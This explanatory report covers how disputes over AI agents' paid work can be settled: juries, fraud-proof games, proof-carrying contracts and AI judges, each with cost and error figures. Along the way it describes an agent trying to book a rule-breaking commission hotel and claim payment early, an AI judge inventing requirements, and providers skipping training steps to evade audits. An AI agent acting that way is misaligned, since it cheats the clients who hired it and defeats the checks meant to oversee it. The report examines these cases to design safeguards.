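Kleros' response to critics argues that stakes and slashing make lazy voting unprofitable on average. In the example, this is true only when the other jurors read the evidence. The response also addresses the concern that jurors will settle on whatever the least sophisticated of them would notice. In the supplier job, that might be a log full of success messages or a long, neatly formatted summary.

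More recently, Kleros (2026) has studied penalties that depend on how difficult a case seems from the other jurors' answers. Honest jurors would then risk less on ambiguous cases. This should help with the summary, but the estimate of difficulty still comes from other jurors, who may not have read the summary either.

### Paying indifferent jurors to study the evidence

In *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, Caragiannis and Schwartzbach (2022) analyse jurors who care only about their pay. Each juror decides how much effort to spend on the case and whether to vote for or against what they find. A juror who makes no effort is right half the time. Effort makes well-informed jurors more accurate and misinformed jurors less accurate, and nobody knows which kind a given juror is. The model assumes that the question has two possible answers, one of them true, and that jurors don't communicate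 but can see how similar cases ended.

They prove two discouraging results for any payment that depends on how many jurors voted the same way. First, if nobody else makes an effort, no juror gains by making one, so universal guessing is always an equilibrium. Second, every equilibrium has a mirror image in which the jurors work just as hard but cast the opposite votes, so a jury that could settle into being right 95% of the time could also settle into being wrong 95% of the time.

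Payments to jurors can be set so that, in equilibrium, any chosen share of them between half and all votes for the truth on average. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach show how to compute the cheapest such payments. Jurors do the work only if the extra pay they expect for the true answer over the false one covers their effort.

The three-juror panel shows how this works. Assume that all the jurors are well informed, that $1.39 worth of a juror's time raises accuracy from 50% to 75%, and that each further $1.39 halves the remaining chance of error. With a $5 fee and a $20 penalty, there are three equilibria:

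| Accuracy of each juror | Cost of effort | Pay after effort |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $5.00 |
| 60% | $0.45 | $4.55 |
| 90% | $3.22 | $1.78 |

The middle equilibrium is unstable, so a small change in effort would push the jurors towards one of the others. If each juror were right 90% of the time, the panel would be right 97% of the time, but its members would earn much less than if they all guessed. If halving a juror's chance of error cost more than about $2.17, guessing would be the only equilibrium.

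Caragiannis and Schwartzbach also ran simulations with 100 jurors who adjusted their effort and votes after seeing how the others had voted. When the reward was low, the rulings were mostly random. Once the reward passed a threshold, juries became very reliable if most jurors were well informed and very unreliable if most were misinformed. The rulings also stayed random unless jurors made a real effort from the start. A new court for agent jobs would therefore need jurors who did careful work before they had any evidence that others would.

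In *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, Beccuti and Schneider (2026) study a similar problem among paid delegates who vote on blockchain proposals. If only a winning majority gets paid and all delegates make the same positive effort, each does strictly better by voting honestly when the others do. Dishonest equilibria can also exist. They prove that when one answer is more likely from the start, no payment rule can make honesty strictly better at every level of effort. Delegates who have learned little will vote for the likely answer even if their own evidence points the other way, and a better-informed delegate may gain nothing by disagreeing.

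They also find that if the budget is fixed and all members put in equal effort, a growing committee eventually does no better than always choosing the more likely answer, because each member is paid for less and less work. Kleros and Accord avoid this by charging a new fee for every juror on an appeal panel. UMA's staking rewards, by contrast, do not increase with the number of voters or disputes.

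### A coin toss as the arbiter

*An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020) describes an earlier contract that shows what happens if a jury learns nothing from the evidence. A dissatisfied buyer posts a wager, and the seller must match it or concede the dispute. The winner gets the escrowed money and their own wager back, and the loser's wager pays the arbiter.

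Suppose the price is x, the wager is λ and the arbiter is wrong with probability γ. An honest provider should fight a false complaint if (1 − γ)x is greater than γλ. A dishonest provider should give up if γx is less than (1 − γ)λ. For the $500 job and an arbiter that is wrong 10% of the time, any wager between $56 and $4,500 meets both conditions. At a 40% error rate, the range shrinks to between $333 and $750, and at 50% no wager meets both conditions.

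With a coin toss and a $500 wager, both sides break even on average by cheating. A provider that delivered nothing is equally likely to win or lose $500. A client that complains about a good file pays either nothing or $1,000, which averages to the $500 it owed. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but only because cheating is no better. If a few honest providers gave up instead of risking another $500, false complaints would become profitable.

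Schwartzbach points out that a jury on flat pay may be no better than a coin flip, because jurors can guess instead of doing the work. Kleros tries to prevent this with its rewards. Their success depends on Kleros' error rate, and Schwartzbach wrote in 2020 that nobody had studied it empirically.

### Kleros in practice

Kleros had settled more than 1,500 disputes by 2023, according to Gangemi and Manzano Kharman. The disputes involved escrow payments, insurance claims, token listings and entries on curated lists, among other things. A similar service, Aragon Court, had settled fewer than 50. These totals show that people will use a drawn jury and that it can produce rulings, but not how often jurors agreed with the ruling, how often the loser appealed, or how often a larger panel reversed a smaller one.

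Even the rates of juror agreement, appeal and reversal would not measure accuracy. Three jurors who approve every file without reading it will always agree. A low appeal rate, like UMA's low dispute rate, doesn't prove that the answers are right, and a reversal shows only that two panels disagreed, not which was right.

A better test would give juries cases whose answers the tester already knew, such as supplier files with planted errors, without telling the jurors. If the juries decided 60 cases and got them all right, the tester could be 95% confident that their error rate was below 5%. At Schuh's example fee of $15 a case, the test would cost $900, although jurors might not read much of each case at that rate.

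Adding jurors makes a panel more accurate if each juror is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. Schuh calculates that when each juror is right 55% of the time, a panel of three is right 57% of the time and a panel of 31 is right 71% of the time. The calculation assumes that jurors make mistakes independently, but jurors who all read the same forged log will probably make the same mistake.

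### What a jury would need to see

Checking accuracy from scratch is too expensive for the $500 job. If all three jurors looked up 100 records each, the panel would cost about $200. The penalty would also have to be large. Suppose half of all disputed files are good and the other two jurors check their samples. If samples always gave the right answer, the fee and penalty together would have to exceed $134 per juror for checking a $67 sample to pay better than approving every file unread. But a sample of 100 records misses about a quarter of bad files, so jurors who drew separate samples would often disagree, and the fee and penalty would have to total about $460 per juror.

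It would be cheaper for the client to attach a register extract for each record in a random sample. A public random number generated after delivery should select the records, so neither side can choose favourable ones. The provider could contest individual extracts, and each juror could verify ten of them in 20 minutes, for about $7. The jurors would also need the order, the input and delivered files for the sample, and an agreed rule on whether 98% refers to records or fields.

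To judge the summary, jurors need to know who was supposed to use it and for what. They are much more likely to agree for the right reason if they are asked "Can a buyer use this to compare the suppliers' prices?" than "Is this usable?" Both sides should agree on the question when they sign the order.

The evidence has to include material from both sides. Accord fixes the evidence for the first round when someone files the dispute, so a client filing alone could leave out the provider's log. An escrow program could prevent this by collecting documents from both parties and filing them together.

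Anyone can buy tokens and vote in UMA, so showing confidential evidence to all its voters amounts to publishing it. In Schuh's design, the filer can encrypt the evidence for an operator, who decrypts it and encrypts it again for each drawn juror. The jurors compare the file's fingerprint with the one on the blockchain, so the operator can't substitute another file unnoticed. But the operator can read the evidence and could leak it or withhold it from some jurors. The filer can avoid the operator by sending the file directly to the jurors.

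Jurors can still leak the evidence. If a case goes through all three appeals, up to 56 people see it, and the client knows them only by their account keys. An Accord court can require a professional credential, but this doesn't necessarily reveal a juror's name, so the client may be unable to identify anyone to sue.

For the accuracy question, the client could hide prices and contract terms and show only the 100 sampled records, 5% of the file. That would still reveal the names and addresses of 100 suppliers. The summary covers all the suppliers and may be impossible to judge without the prices. A client that can't show the summary to strangers would be better off naming an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

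## Settling a dispute by re-running or proving the work

Jurors try to predict one another because they can't look up the right answer, whereas anyone with enough computing power can check a computation by repeating it. But the party settling the dispute often has much less computing power than the parties who did the work. A smart contract can't run a language model, and a client who could easily redo a large computation wouldn't have paid someone else to do it.

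### Finding the first wrong step

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) described a solution called refereed delegation of computation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) explains the idea behind it. If two parties run the same program on the same input and report different results, there must be a first step at which their runs differ. The referee only has to find that step and execute it.

Suppose a provider and a challenger disagree about the output of a program with a billion steps. The referee asks each for a fingerprint of the computer's memory after step 500 million. If the fingerprints match, the first difference is in the second half of the run. Otherwise, it is in the first half. The referee then asks for fingerprints at the midpoint of that half.

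| Rounds completed | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 10 | About 977,000 |
| 20 | About 954 |
| 30 | 1 |

After 30 rounds, the referee has a starting point that both parties accept and two different claims about what the next step produces. Running that step shows that at least one of the claims is wrong. A program a thousand times longer would need only ten more rounds.

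The method needs only one honest party, while a vote needs an honest majority. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ten checkers, each equally likely to be honest or dishonest. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest, but only about a 38% chance that most of them are. Both figures assume the checkers are independent, but Arun and colleagues warn that providers using the same data centre may fail together. If both parties to a dispute are dishonest, the referee can expose one of them and still accept the other's wrong answer.

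*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2019) describes Truebit's verification game, in which a Solver submits a result, a Challenger disputes it, and the two narrow down their disagreement round by round. The computers that maintain Ethereum act as the referee, enforcing the rules and checking the step that remains in dispute. A Challenger who raises a false alarm pays for the resources the false alarm used.

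Truebit's planted errors give Challengers a reason to check honest work. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposed instead giving every task to several Solvers and playing the verification game if their answers differ. This makes every job more expensive, but each Solver has to submit an answer, so none can skip the work and stay silent.

### The disputes that Arbitrum and Optimism can settle

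The largest users of this method are rollups, networks that process transactions outside Ethereum and regularly report the resulting balances to it. The three leading rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, held more than $30 billion in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025). A false report could let someone withdraw other people's money, so anyone may challenge a report before it becomes final.

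Arbitrum's *BoLD* and *OP Mainnet*, a page on the rollup-monitoring site L2BEAT, give the current rules for each group's main network. Amounts are in ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency.

| | Arbitrum One | OP Mainnet |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 6.4 days to challenge | A clock of 3.5 days for each side |
| Bond for a report | 3,600 ETH | 0.08 ETH |
| Later bonds | 555 and 79 ETH, as the dispute moves to smaller steps | Each about 9.5% larger than the last, 691 ETH in total for a full game |
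| Longest search | 68 halvings | 73 levels |
| Who gets the losers' bonds | The network's treasury | The winners |

Arbitrum (2024) based its large bond on the cost of delay. Its bridge to Ethereum held about $3.4 billion, and at 5% a year, an extra week's delay would cost the owners about $3.27 million. An attacker who is certain to lose can still cause that delay, so the bond should cost the attacker more than the delay costs everyone else. At the same rate, a week's delay on the $500 job would cost 48 cents. An escrow for agents could therefore use much smaller bonds, at least to protect against delay.

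Few honest people have 3,600 ETH to spare, so Arbitrum lets them pool their money. On OP Mainnet, starting a dispute is cheap but finishing one is expensive, since the last move alone costs about 60 ETH. In both systems, an attacker can make many false claims to try to exhaust the defenders' funds. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD* states that the right result is guaranteed only if at least one honest participant still has the resources to take part.

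An attacker can also use several accounts. Arbitrum's earlier system made an honest party face its opponents one at a time, so an attacker could prolong a dispute by using another account after each defeat. BoLD puts all rival claims into one contest, and Arbitrum says a challenge now adds at most one more period, for a total of about 12.8 days. On OP Mainnet, an attacker that plays both sides of a dispute wins back its own bonds and loses only transaction fees. Extra time for late moves can also lengthen a full game there by up to ten days. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that both designs, and a third from Cartesi, are still vulnerable to attackers with many accounts.

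### Why the window lasts about a week

Every move in these disputes is an Ethereum transaction, and an attacker can pay the people who assemble Ethereum's blocks to leave out the defender's moves. Berger and colleagues calculate how much this would cost. In their simplest model, the defender has a budget of D for fees and has to make N moves within a window of T blocks. The defender offers D/N for each move, and the attacker has to match that offer in all but N − 1 of the blocks. The attacker can therefore block the defender with a budget of at least D(T − N + 1)/N.

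Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, and a BoLD dispute can take about 60 moves. If the defender has $100 for fees, the attacker needs the following amounts:

| Window | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|
| 6.4 days | About $76,700 |
| 1 day | About $11,900 |
| 1 hour | About $400 |

A one-hour window would therefore be too short for the $500 job, because blocking the defence would cost less than the job is worth. Reducing the number of moves would help. If the parties split the disputed steps into many parts each round, and the defender needed only ten moves, blocking those moves for an hour would cost about $2,900.

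Designers chose the present windows of about seven days mainly because of the risk of outright censorship, rather than bribery. Berger and colleagues explain that the designers expect Ethereum's users to respond within that time if a group gains enough control to censor transactions.

### When the referee has a bug

Faulty dispute software can still produce a wrong result. OP Mainnet opened its challenge system in June 2024, according to The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization* (2024). The Optimism Foundation later switched back to approved participants while it fixed faults that auditors had found. Two of the faults were serious, but nobody had exploited any of them, according to The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits*.

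Optimism's *Vulnerability disclosure* later described another bug, which could make disputes end with the wrong result under certain conditions. Optimism's *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* described two other vulnerabilities, which an upgrade fixed. L2BEAT also found that the dispute program on another network that uses Optimism's software would crash if anyone ran it.

Optimism plans for such bugs. Its operators monitor disputes, can cancel a faulty one and can restrict the system to approved participants. The foundation and an elected council can also replace OP Mainnet's contracts immediately. These powers protect users from software errors, but they also let people overrule the calculation. Anyone using a similar system for agent payments would need to know who those people are.

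### Why two honest runs can differ

Re-running a language model can also fail to settle a dispute, because two honest parties can run the same model on the same input and get slightly different numbers. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds down to 1,000 both times. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010.

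Graphics processors split sums among many small units, and different chips split them differently, so their results can differ slightly. A tiny difference can change which word a model writes next, and everything after that may change too. The halving game would then find a step where the runs differed even though nobody had cheated. Developers either force every machine to produce identical numbers or accept small differences.

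| System | How it handles the differences | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| opML | Uses fixed-point arithmetic and software that rounds identically everywhere | Ran a 7-billion-parameter model on an ordinary PC with 32 GB of memory |
| Verde | Fixes the order of operations on every machine | 58% more time to run a 1-billion-parameter model and 67% more to train it, on one A100 chip |
| Thinking Machines Lab's method | Gives the same result however many requests the machine handles at once | About 61.5% lower throughput |
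| TAO | Accepts differences within a measured range | 0.3% more time on an 8-billion-parameter model |

opML finds the disputed operation in the model first, with ordinary fast hardware, and then the disputed instruction inside that operation. Only the second search uses the slow virtual machine that Ethereum can check.

Verde, from the company Gensyn, also works in two stages. For a training dispute, it finds the first training step where the runs differ, then the first operation within that step where they differ, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee runs only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the whole model. If the parties save 20 checkpoints at each level of the search, they repeat less than 6% of the training. With 100 checkpoints they repeat about 1%, but they need several terabytes of storage for a model with 8 billion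 parameters.

The client also has to pay at least two providers for the same work. With the 58% overhead, running the 1-billion-parameter model twice costs about 3.2 times as much as one ordinary run. On the T4, an older chip, the overhead was 218%, so two runs would cost more than six times as much. Verde's 2025 tests used one chip per machine and high-precision numbers, while providers usually run large models on many chips with lower precision.

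*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab traced most differences between repeated runs to the number of requests a machine was handling at once. With the lab's changes, a model gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs. LLM-42, a later project, enforces identical outputs only for requests that need them, so a provider could limit the overhead to jobs that might be disputed.

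Exact reproduction is feasible under controlled conditions. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, reproduced 2,100 training steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Exact reproduction may still be infeasible in an open market where providers use whatever hardware they have. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which calls exact reproduction infeasible, checks instead that a run stays close to a reference model.

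*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed for such a market. The researchers ran each model on four types of chip, measured how much each operation's results normally varied, and set limits at three times that variation. Honest runs triggered no disputes in their tests. A dispute took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger had to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as one pass through the model.

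When only one operation remains in dispute, TAO can check its result against a theoretical limit on rounding errors, but that limit is loose enough that up to 2.4% of attacks on the language model succeeded. Alternatively, a committee can repeat the operation, check the result against tighter, measured limits, and vote. No attacks succeeded against those limits, but the committee needs an honest majority. Its task is still much easier than a jury's because each member can calculate the answer.

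These figures are for a single pass. A language model makes a new pass for each token it writes, so an agent may make many thousands of passes during a job. It may also call outside tools between passes. A website it used may have changed since the first run, so a re-run has to use saved copies of the tools' replies. TAO also needs access to the model's weights, which a provider using a closed model usually can't supply.

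Re-running can also expose the client's data. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) points out that opML needs a full record of the run, which raises privacy concerns about users' prompts. In the supplier job, that record would include the file the client wants to keep private.

### Making sure someone re-runs the work

These disputes can start only if someone has checked the result and found a difference. Conway and colleagues propose an "attention challenge", in which the provider first posts only a fingerprint of its answer. Each checker computes the answer and combines it with its own address to get an effectively random number. If the number is below a set threshold, the checker must respond or lose a deposit. A checker needs to know the answer to tell whether it has to respond.

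Checking is worthwhile for a checker if the chance of having to respond, multiplied by the deposit, exceeds the cost of the check. Conway and colleagues give an example with a one-in-a-thousand chance, a $1 deposit and a check costing $0.001. With these numbers the checker only breaks even, so the deposit should be slightly larger. A lazy checker could also buy the answer from someone who had done the work.

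Xia and colleagues have an auditor repeat a random sample of steps from a fine-tuning run. The provider records the run and seals the records before learning which steps the auditor will repeat. If the auditor picks 10 of 200 steps at random, it has a 5% chance of catching the false step when there is only one, and a 41% chance of catching at least one when there are ten. Favoring steps with unusual readings cut audit time, compared with random selection, by 49% and 67% in two tests where the learning rate had changed. But when the provider had skipped steps without producing unusual readings, this method took 38% longer than random selection.

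### Proof before payment

Under the methods described so far, the provider is paid unless someone finds an error in time. If the provider instead proves before payment that it ran the program correctly, no challenge window is needed. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing the program's private data, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

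*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) uses a different kind of proof, which shows that an agent's actions satisfy an agreement but doesn't cover the calculations inside the model. The client and provider write the agreement in a formal language, with rules that must hold throughout the job, a goal that triggers payment and a deadline. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the escrow and controls the agent's tools. Before each use of a tool, the agent must prove that the rules will still hold whatever the tool returns. The Airlock checks the proof and then carries out the action.

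In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The escrow holds €300. The trip may cost at most €2,000, every hotel must have a rating of at least 7, and the passport may go only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so the agent cannot prove that the booking follows the rules. It asks for a rating and gets a 5, and when it asks again, it gets the same recorded answer.

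The agent then arranges the trip and tries to collect the money while the visa is still pending. This also fails, because the agent can't yet prove that the goal has been met. Once the Airlock's records show the bookings and the visa, the agent can prove it, and the Airlock releases the €300. The family doesn't have to approve the payment and can't block it. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

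Settling a dispute by proof removes the evaluator, who under ERC-8183 might never answer, but a provider can still do the work and go unpaid if it cannot prove completion before the deadline. The provider has to find the proof, which can be difficult, although checking it is easy.

The parties have to trust the small program that checks proofs, the rest of the Airlock's software, and the descriptions of what each tool does, but not each other or the agent. They can confirm that the Airlock is the version they agreed on by running it on secure hardware, a protected part of a chip that can certify which program it is running. This requires them to trust the chip's maker.

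The tool descriptions are probably the hardest of these to trust. If the booking tool reports a confirmed room that the hotel never reserved, the agent can give a valid proof and collect the €300, and the family will have no room. Ciliberto and colleagues make someone responsible for each such assumption, which would help the family recover its loss but not prevent it.

### A valid proof and a dissatisfied client

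Re-running a program shows that it produces a given output from a given input. A proof shows that a formal condition holds, given the recorded facts and the assumptions about the tools. Neither can show that the input was true or that the condition expressed what the client wanted. In Xia and colleagues' system, for example, a provider that trains a model correctly on harmful data passes the audit if it registered the data beforehand. Ciliberto and colleagues also acknowledge that enforcing an agreement cannot correct mistakes in its terms.

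These methods work best for checking the first part of the $500 job, whether the client's script ran on the 2,000 records. The script probably takes seconds, so an evaluator can repeat the whole run instead of playing the halving game. But if the script has a bug that deletes every postcode, a correct run will delete them too, and the provider will have done what the order required even though the client's file is damaged.

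For accuracy, the parties could require at least 1,960 of the 2,000 records to match the company register. This wording makes clear that 98% refers to records, not fields. If the register accepts automated queries, a program can check every record, which avoids the $67 cost and the errors of having a person check a sample. But this only confirms that the file matches the register. Suppose 60 suppliers have moved and the register still lists their old addresses. A provider that phoned them and entered the new addresses would score 97% at best and go unpaid, while one that copied the register could score 100%.

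The summary is the hardest part to specify formally. A program can check that it mentions every supplier and that its totals agree with the file, but a summary could pass both checks and still be something a buyer couldn't use. The draft dispute protocol ADRP deals with this by letting a panel's ruling override a valid proof.

Proof-carrying contracts let the parties appoint an "expert" for such questions, such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and treat its verdict as true. A proof could then show that the model rated the summary usable, but that rating could still be wrong.

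## AI models as judges of agents' work

An AI model can rule on questions that no proof covers, such as whether the supplier summary is usable, and can answer within minutes. The simplest AI judge is a single prompt that contains the order, the deliverable and a request for a pass or fail verdict. If the only evidence in the prompt is the provider's own report, the judge has to take the provider's word for what happened.

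### What a careful judge looks at

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for web agents called the Universal Verifier. Before seeing the run, a model turns the order into a list of separate criteria, because a model that writes and scores the criteria in one step tends to tailor them to whatever the agent did. The model then rates each screenshot for relevance to each criterion and scores the criteria from the most relevant screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's own claims. Another pass checks for things the client never ordered, such as a warranty bought along with a product.

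Early versions of the judge often invented requirements that were not in the order, which could cost an honest provider its pay. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of the judge's improvement to better criteria. In the supplier job, the client and provider could approve the list of criteria before work starts.

The Universal Verifier gives separate verdicts on how well the agent worked and on whether the client got what they wanted. If a login page blocks an agent that did everything right, the agent gets full marks for its work but fails on the outcome. A payment contract has to specify which verdict determines payment. Few clients would want to pay for a task that wasn't completed, however well the agent worked, but a provider that risks going unpaid in such cases will charge more.

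In *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the judge can open files, query databases or take new screenshots on the machine the agent used after the agent stops. It can use the agent's claim to have finished as a guide to where to look, but not as proof that a requirement was met. To declare a requirement unmet, the judge needs contrary findings from separate checks. It can abstain if the evidence is inconclusive.

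In the supplier job, such a judge could rerun the client's script and look up a sample of addresses. The escrow contract would also need a rule for abstentions, because under ERC-8183 an abstention would end in a refund.

### Bad work passed and good work failed

A judge's error either releases payment for a failed job (a false pass) or withholds it for a successful one (a false fail). Rosset and colleagues compared their judge and two older ones, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, with human verdicts on 246 runs by a small web agent. In-house experts labelled 140 of the runs and outside contractors the other 106. Sun and colleagues tested judges on phone, desktop and scientific software, treating the results of each benchmark's official checking program as correct.

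The table gives false passes as a share of failed runs and false fails as a share of successful ones.

| Judge | Tasks | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, on GPT-4o | Web, two sets | 45% and 60% | 24% and 12% |
| WebJudge, on o4-mini | Web, two sets | 22% and 40% | 33% and 12% |
| Universal Verifier, on GPT-5.2 | Web, two sets | 1% and 8% | 32% and 31% |
| Single-prompt judge, on Gemini 3 Flash | Phone, desktop, scientific | 15%, 28% and 25% | 30%, 25% and 40% |
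| Sun and colleagues' judge, on Gemini 3 Flash | Phone, desktop | 8% and 14% | 12% and 29%, including abstentions |

Sun and colleagues' judge abstained on 18% of the phone tasks and 22% of the desktop tasks. When it decided, it was right 95% of the time on phone tasks and 89% of the time on desktop tasks.

Switching a judge to a newer model can make it stricter, so that it catches more bad work but also rejects more good work. When Rosset and colleagues switched WebVoyager's judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, its false passes on the first set fell from 45% to 10%, but its false fails rose from 24% to 44%.

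The Universal Verifier would be a harsh evaluator for an ERC-8183 job, where nobody can appeal. It rarely passes bad work, but an honest provider would lose its $500 in nearly one case in three. It could also encourage false complaints. Suppose the provider has posted a $500 bond, as in the earlier example, and the client challenges good work with a bond of only $50. The client would gain $750 (its $500 payment and half the provider's bond) in the 31% of cases where the verifier wrongly fails good work, and would otherwise lose $50, for an average gain of about $198.

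The judge's approvals are more reliable than its rejections. Suppose 200 jobs are in dispute, half of them good, and the judge errs at the same rates as on the contractors' set. It approves 77 jobs, 8 of them wrongly, and rejects 123, of which 31 were good. A contract could let the approvals stand and send the rejections to a person. If each human ruling costs $50, the average cost is about $31 per dispute.

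A human reviewer should probably judge the work before reading the AI's verdict. After contractors saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly all from pass to fail. Rosset and colleagues say the verifier had found failures that the contractors missed. But a reviewer who reads the AI's explanation first may also adopt its mistakes.

### Mistakes in the answer key

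Some of the judges' apparent errors are errors in the labels. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two researchers rechecked runs on a version of the desktop tasks that Sun and colleagues used. One found 37 successful runs that the checking scripts had marked as failed, and the other found 35; 34 runs were on both lists. In one case the agent had added a column at position D, but the script checked only column C. If a judge correctly passed such a run, its verdict would be counted as a false pass.

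Human labellers can be too generous. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that experts had marked successful in AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 labelled web-agent runs, and considered eight to be failures. In the original AgentRewardBench tests, at least 30% of the runs that each AI judge passed were failures according to the experts' labels.

*MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, includes an audit in which humans overturned ten of the judge's passes and two of its fails. In some of the false passes, the judge had assessed a claim without the record needed to check it. In both false fails, the agent had given the right answer earlier in the conversation, but the judge read only the closing message. Taking a majority of several verdicts did not improve agreement with the humans. Repeating the verdict doesn't give the judge a message it never saw, so the judge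 should see the whole exchange, and an order should state where the provider must put the deliverable.

### UMA's automated proposer

*Inside UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot* (UMA, 2025) describes an AI system that UMA built to propose answers, the first step in its process. The first version sent one question to Perplexity, an AI search service. It sometimes invented facts, and it did badly on questions with exact answers, such as closing prices and baseball scores.

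In the later version, a router sorts the questions. For prices and scores, a short program fetches the figure directly from a data provider. Other questions go to Perplexity, and a filter deletes every sentence that lacks a source link. An "overseer" then checks the answer. If Polymarket's traders put at least an 85% chance on the opposite outcome, the overseer rejects the answer and sends the question back with a hint about what went wrong. After four failed attempts, the bot answers "Too Early", waits five minutes and tries again.

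In July 2025 the bot still started work only after a person had proposed an answer, and it published its recommendations on X without putting up any money. At the launch, UMA said it aimed to connect the bot to the oracle as the bot's accuracy improved.

Kota gives the bot's accuracy as about 90% in one place and about 78% in another. If one proposal in a thousand is wrong, the bot would raise about 110 false alarms for each wrong proposal it catches at 90% accuracy, and about 280 at 78%.

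The price check would not work for the supplier job, because nobody trades on whether a $500 file is accurate. It is also flawed on prediction markets, because prices reflect what traders expect the oracle to decide as well as what happened. In a thinly traded market, someone could also push the price past 85% to delay a correct answer.

### Why agreement with UMA is not accuracy

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested whether models could do the work of UMA's voters. They gave five models the rules of 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had since closed. Each model searched the web and answered three times about each market, and its majority answer counted.

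| Model | Matched the final result | Gave the same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Qwen Max gave the same answer three times in 249 markets but matched the final result in 231, so in at least 18 markets its repeated answer differed from the final result.

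Even the 89.58% may overstate how well a model would do in UMA's place. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but only the prompt enforced this, so a search could have returned a later article that gave the result. The sample also includes every closed market with at least one dispute. Some of these probably closed without a vote, on a second proposal that nobody challenged, and by then the answer may have been obvious.

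UMA's rulings can also be wrong, and traders still contest some of them. Suppose UMA was right in 95% of these markets, and a model matched it in 90%. If each question has two possible answers, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how many of UMA's mistakes it repeated. A developer who tuned a judge to match UMA more closely would also be training it to repeat those mistakes.

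Wen and colleagues also asked four models to predict from the rules alone which markets would end in a dispute. On 1,098 markets, half of them disputed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with 57% correct, while GPT-4o got 40%, which is worse than guessing. Disputes are much rarer in practice. If 1% of markets drew a dispute, only about one in 60 of Claude's dispute predictions would be correct. A model that reads only the order is therefore unlikely to be much help to a client who wants to screen orders for future disputes.

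### When to call in a person

Kota used results from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange whose own staff settle its markets. The test covered 1,189 questions that closed in or after May 2025. Three models received the same search results for each question and answered independently. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables.

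The best single model was right on 82.42% of questions. A majority vote raised this to 82.93%, and weighting the votes by the models' confidence raised it to 83.43%. With weighted votes, accuracy was above 90% for sports and financial questions, 79% for politics and 58% for questions about companies.

Missing evidence caused some of the errors. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of a television show's current season. The search returned ten articles about the season's hosts, none of which mentioned Powell, so all three models answered no, but he did host. In the supplier job, a panel that never received the provider's log could conclude just as confidently that the provider had not run the script.

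Agreement between the models was a useful warning sign, especially in combination with their confidence.

| Models' answers | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 97.87% |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% |
| Split two to one | 211 | 57.82% |

When the models disagreed, their confidence barely mattered. Kota therefore proposes automatically settling only the 47% of questions on which the models agree unanimously and with high confidence, and sending the rest to people. If people ruled correctly on 95% of the rest, the combined system would be right 96.4% of the time. At $50 per human ruling, it would cost about $26 per question on average.

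An agent marketplace would probably have to send more cases to people, because its judge would mostly see disputed jobs, which are harder than the ordinary questions Kota tested. Kota also set the confidence cut-off at the median for those same questions, so the cut-off may work less well on new ones. Circle's planned mix of AI and human jurors would need a similar rule to decide who handles which case.

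### How many independent votes a panel has

Combining models should help if they make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. If all five always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Real panels fall in between. Suppose each judge is still right 90% of the time, but some of its errors occur on cases that all five judges get wrong, and the rest occur independently.

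| Share of errors common to all five | Correlation between two judges' errors | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.1% |
| A quarter | 0.23 | 97.1% |
| Half | 0.47 | 94.9% |
| Three quarters | 0.73 | 92.5% |
| All | 1 | 90.0% |

When half the errors are common, no number of extra judges can raise accuracy above 95%, because 5% of cases fool everyone.

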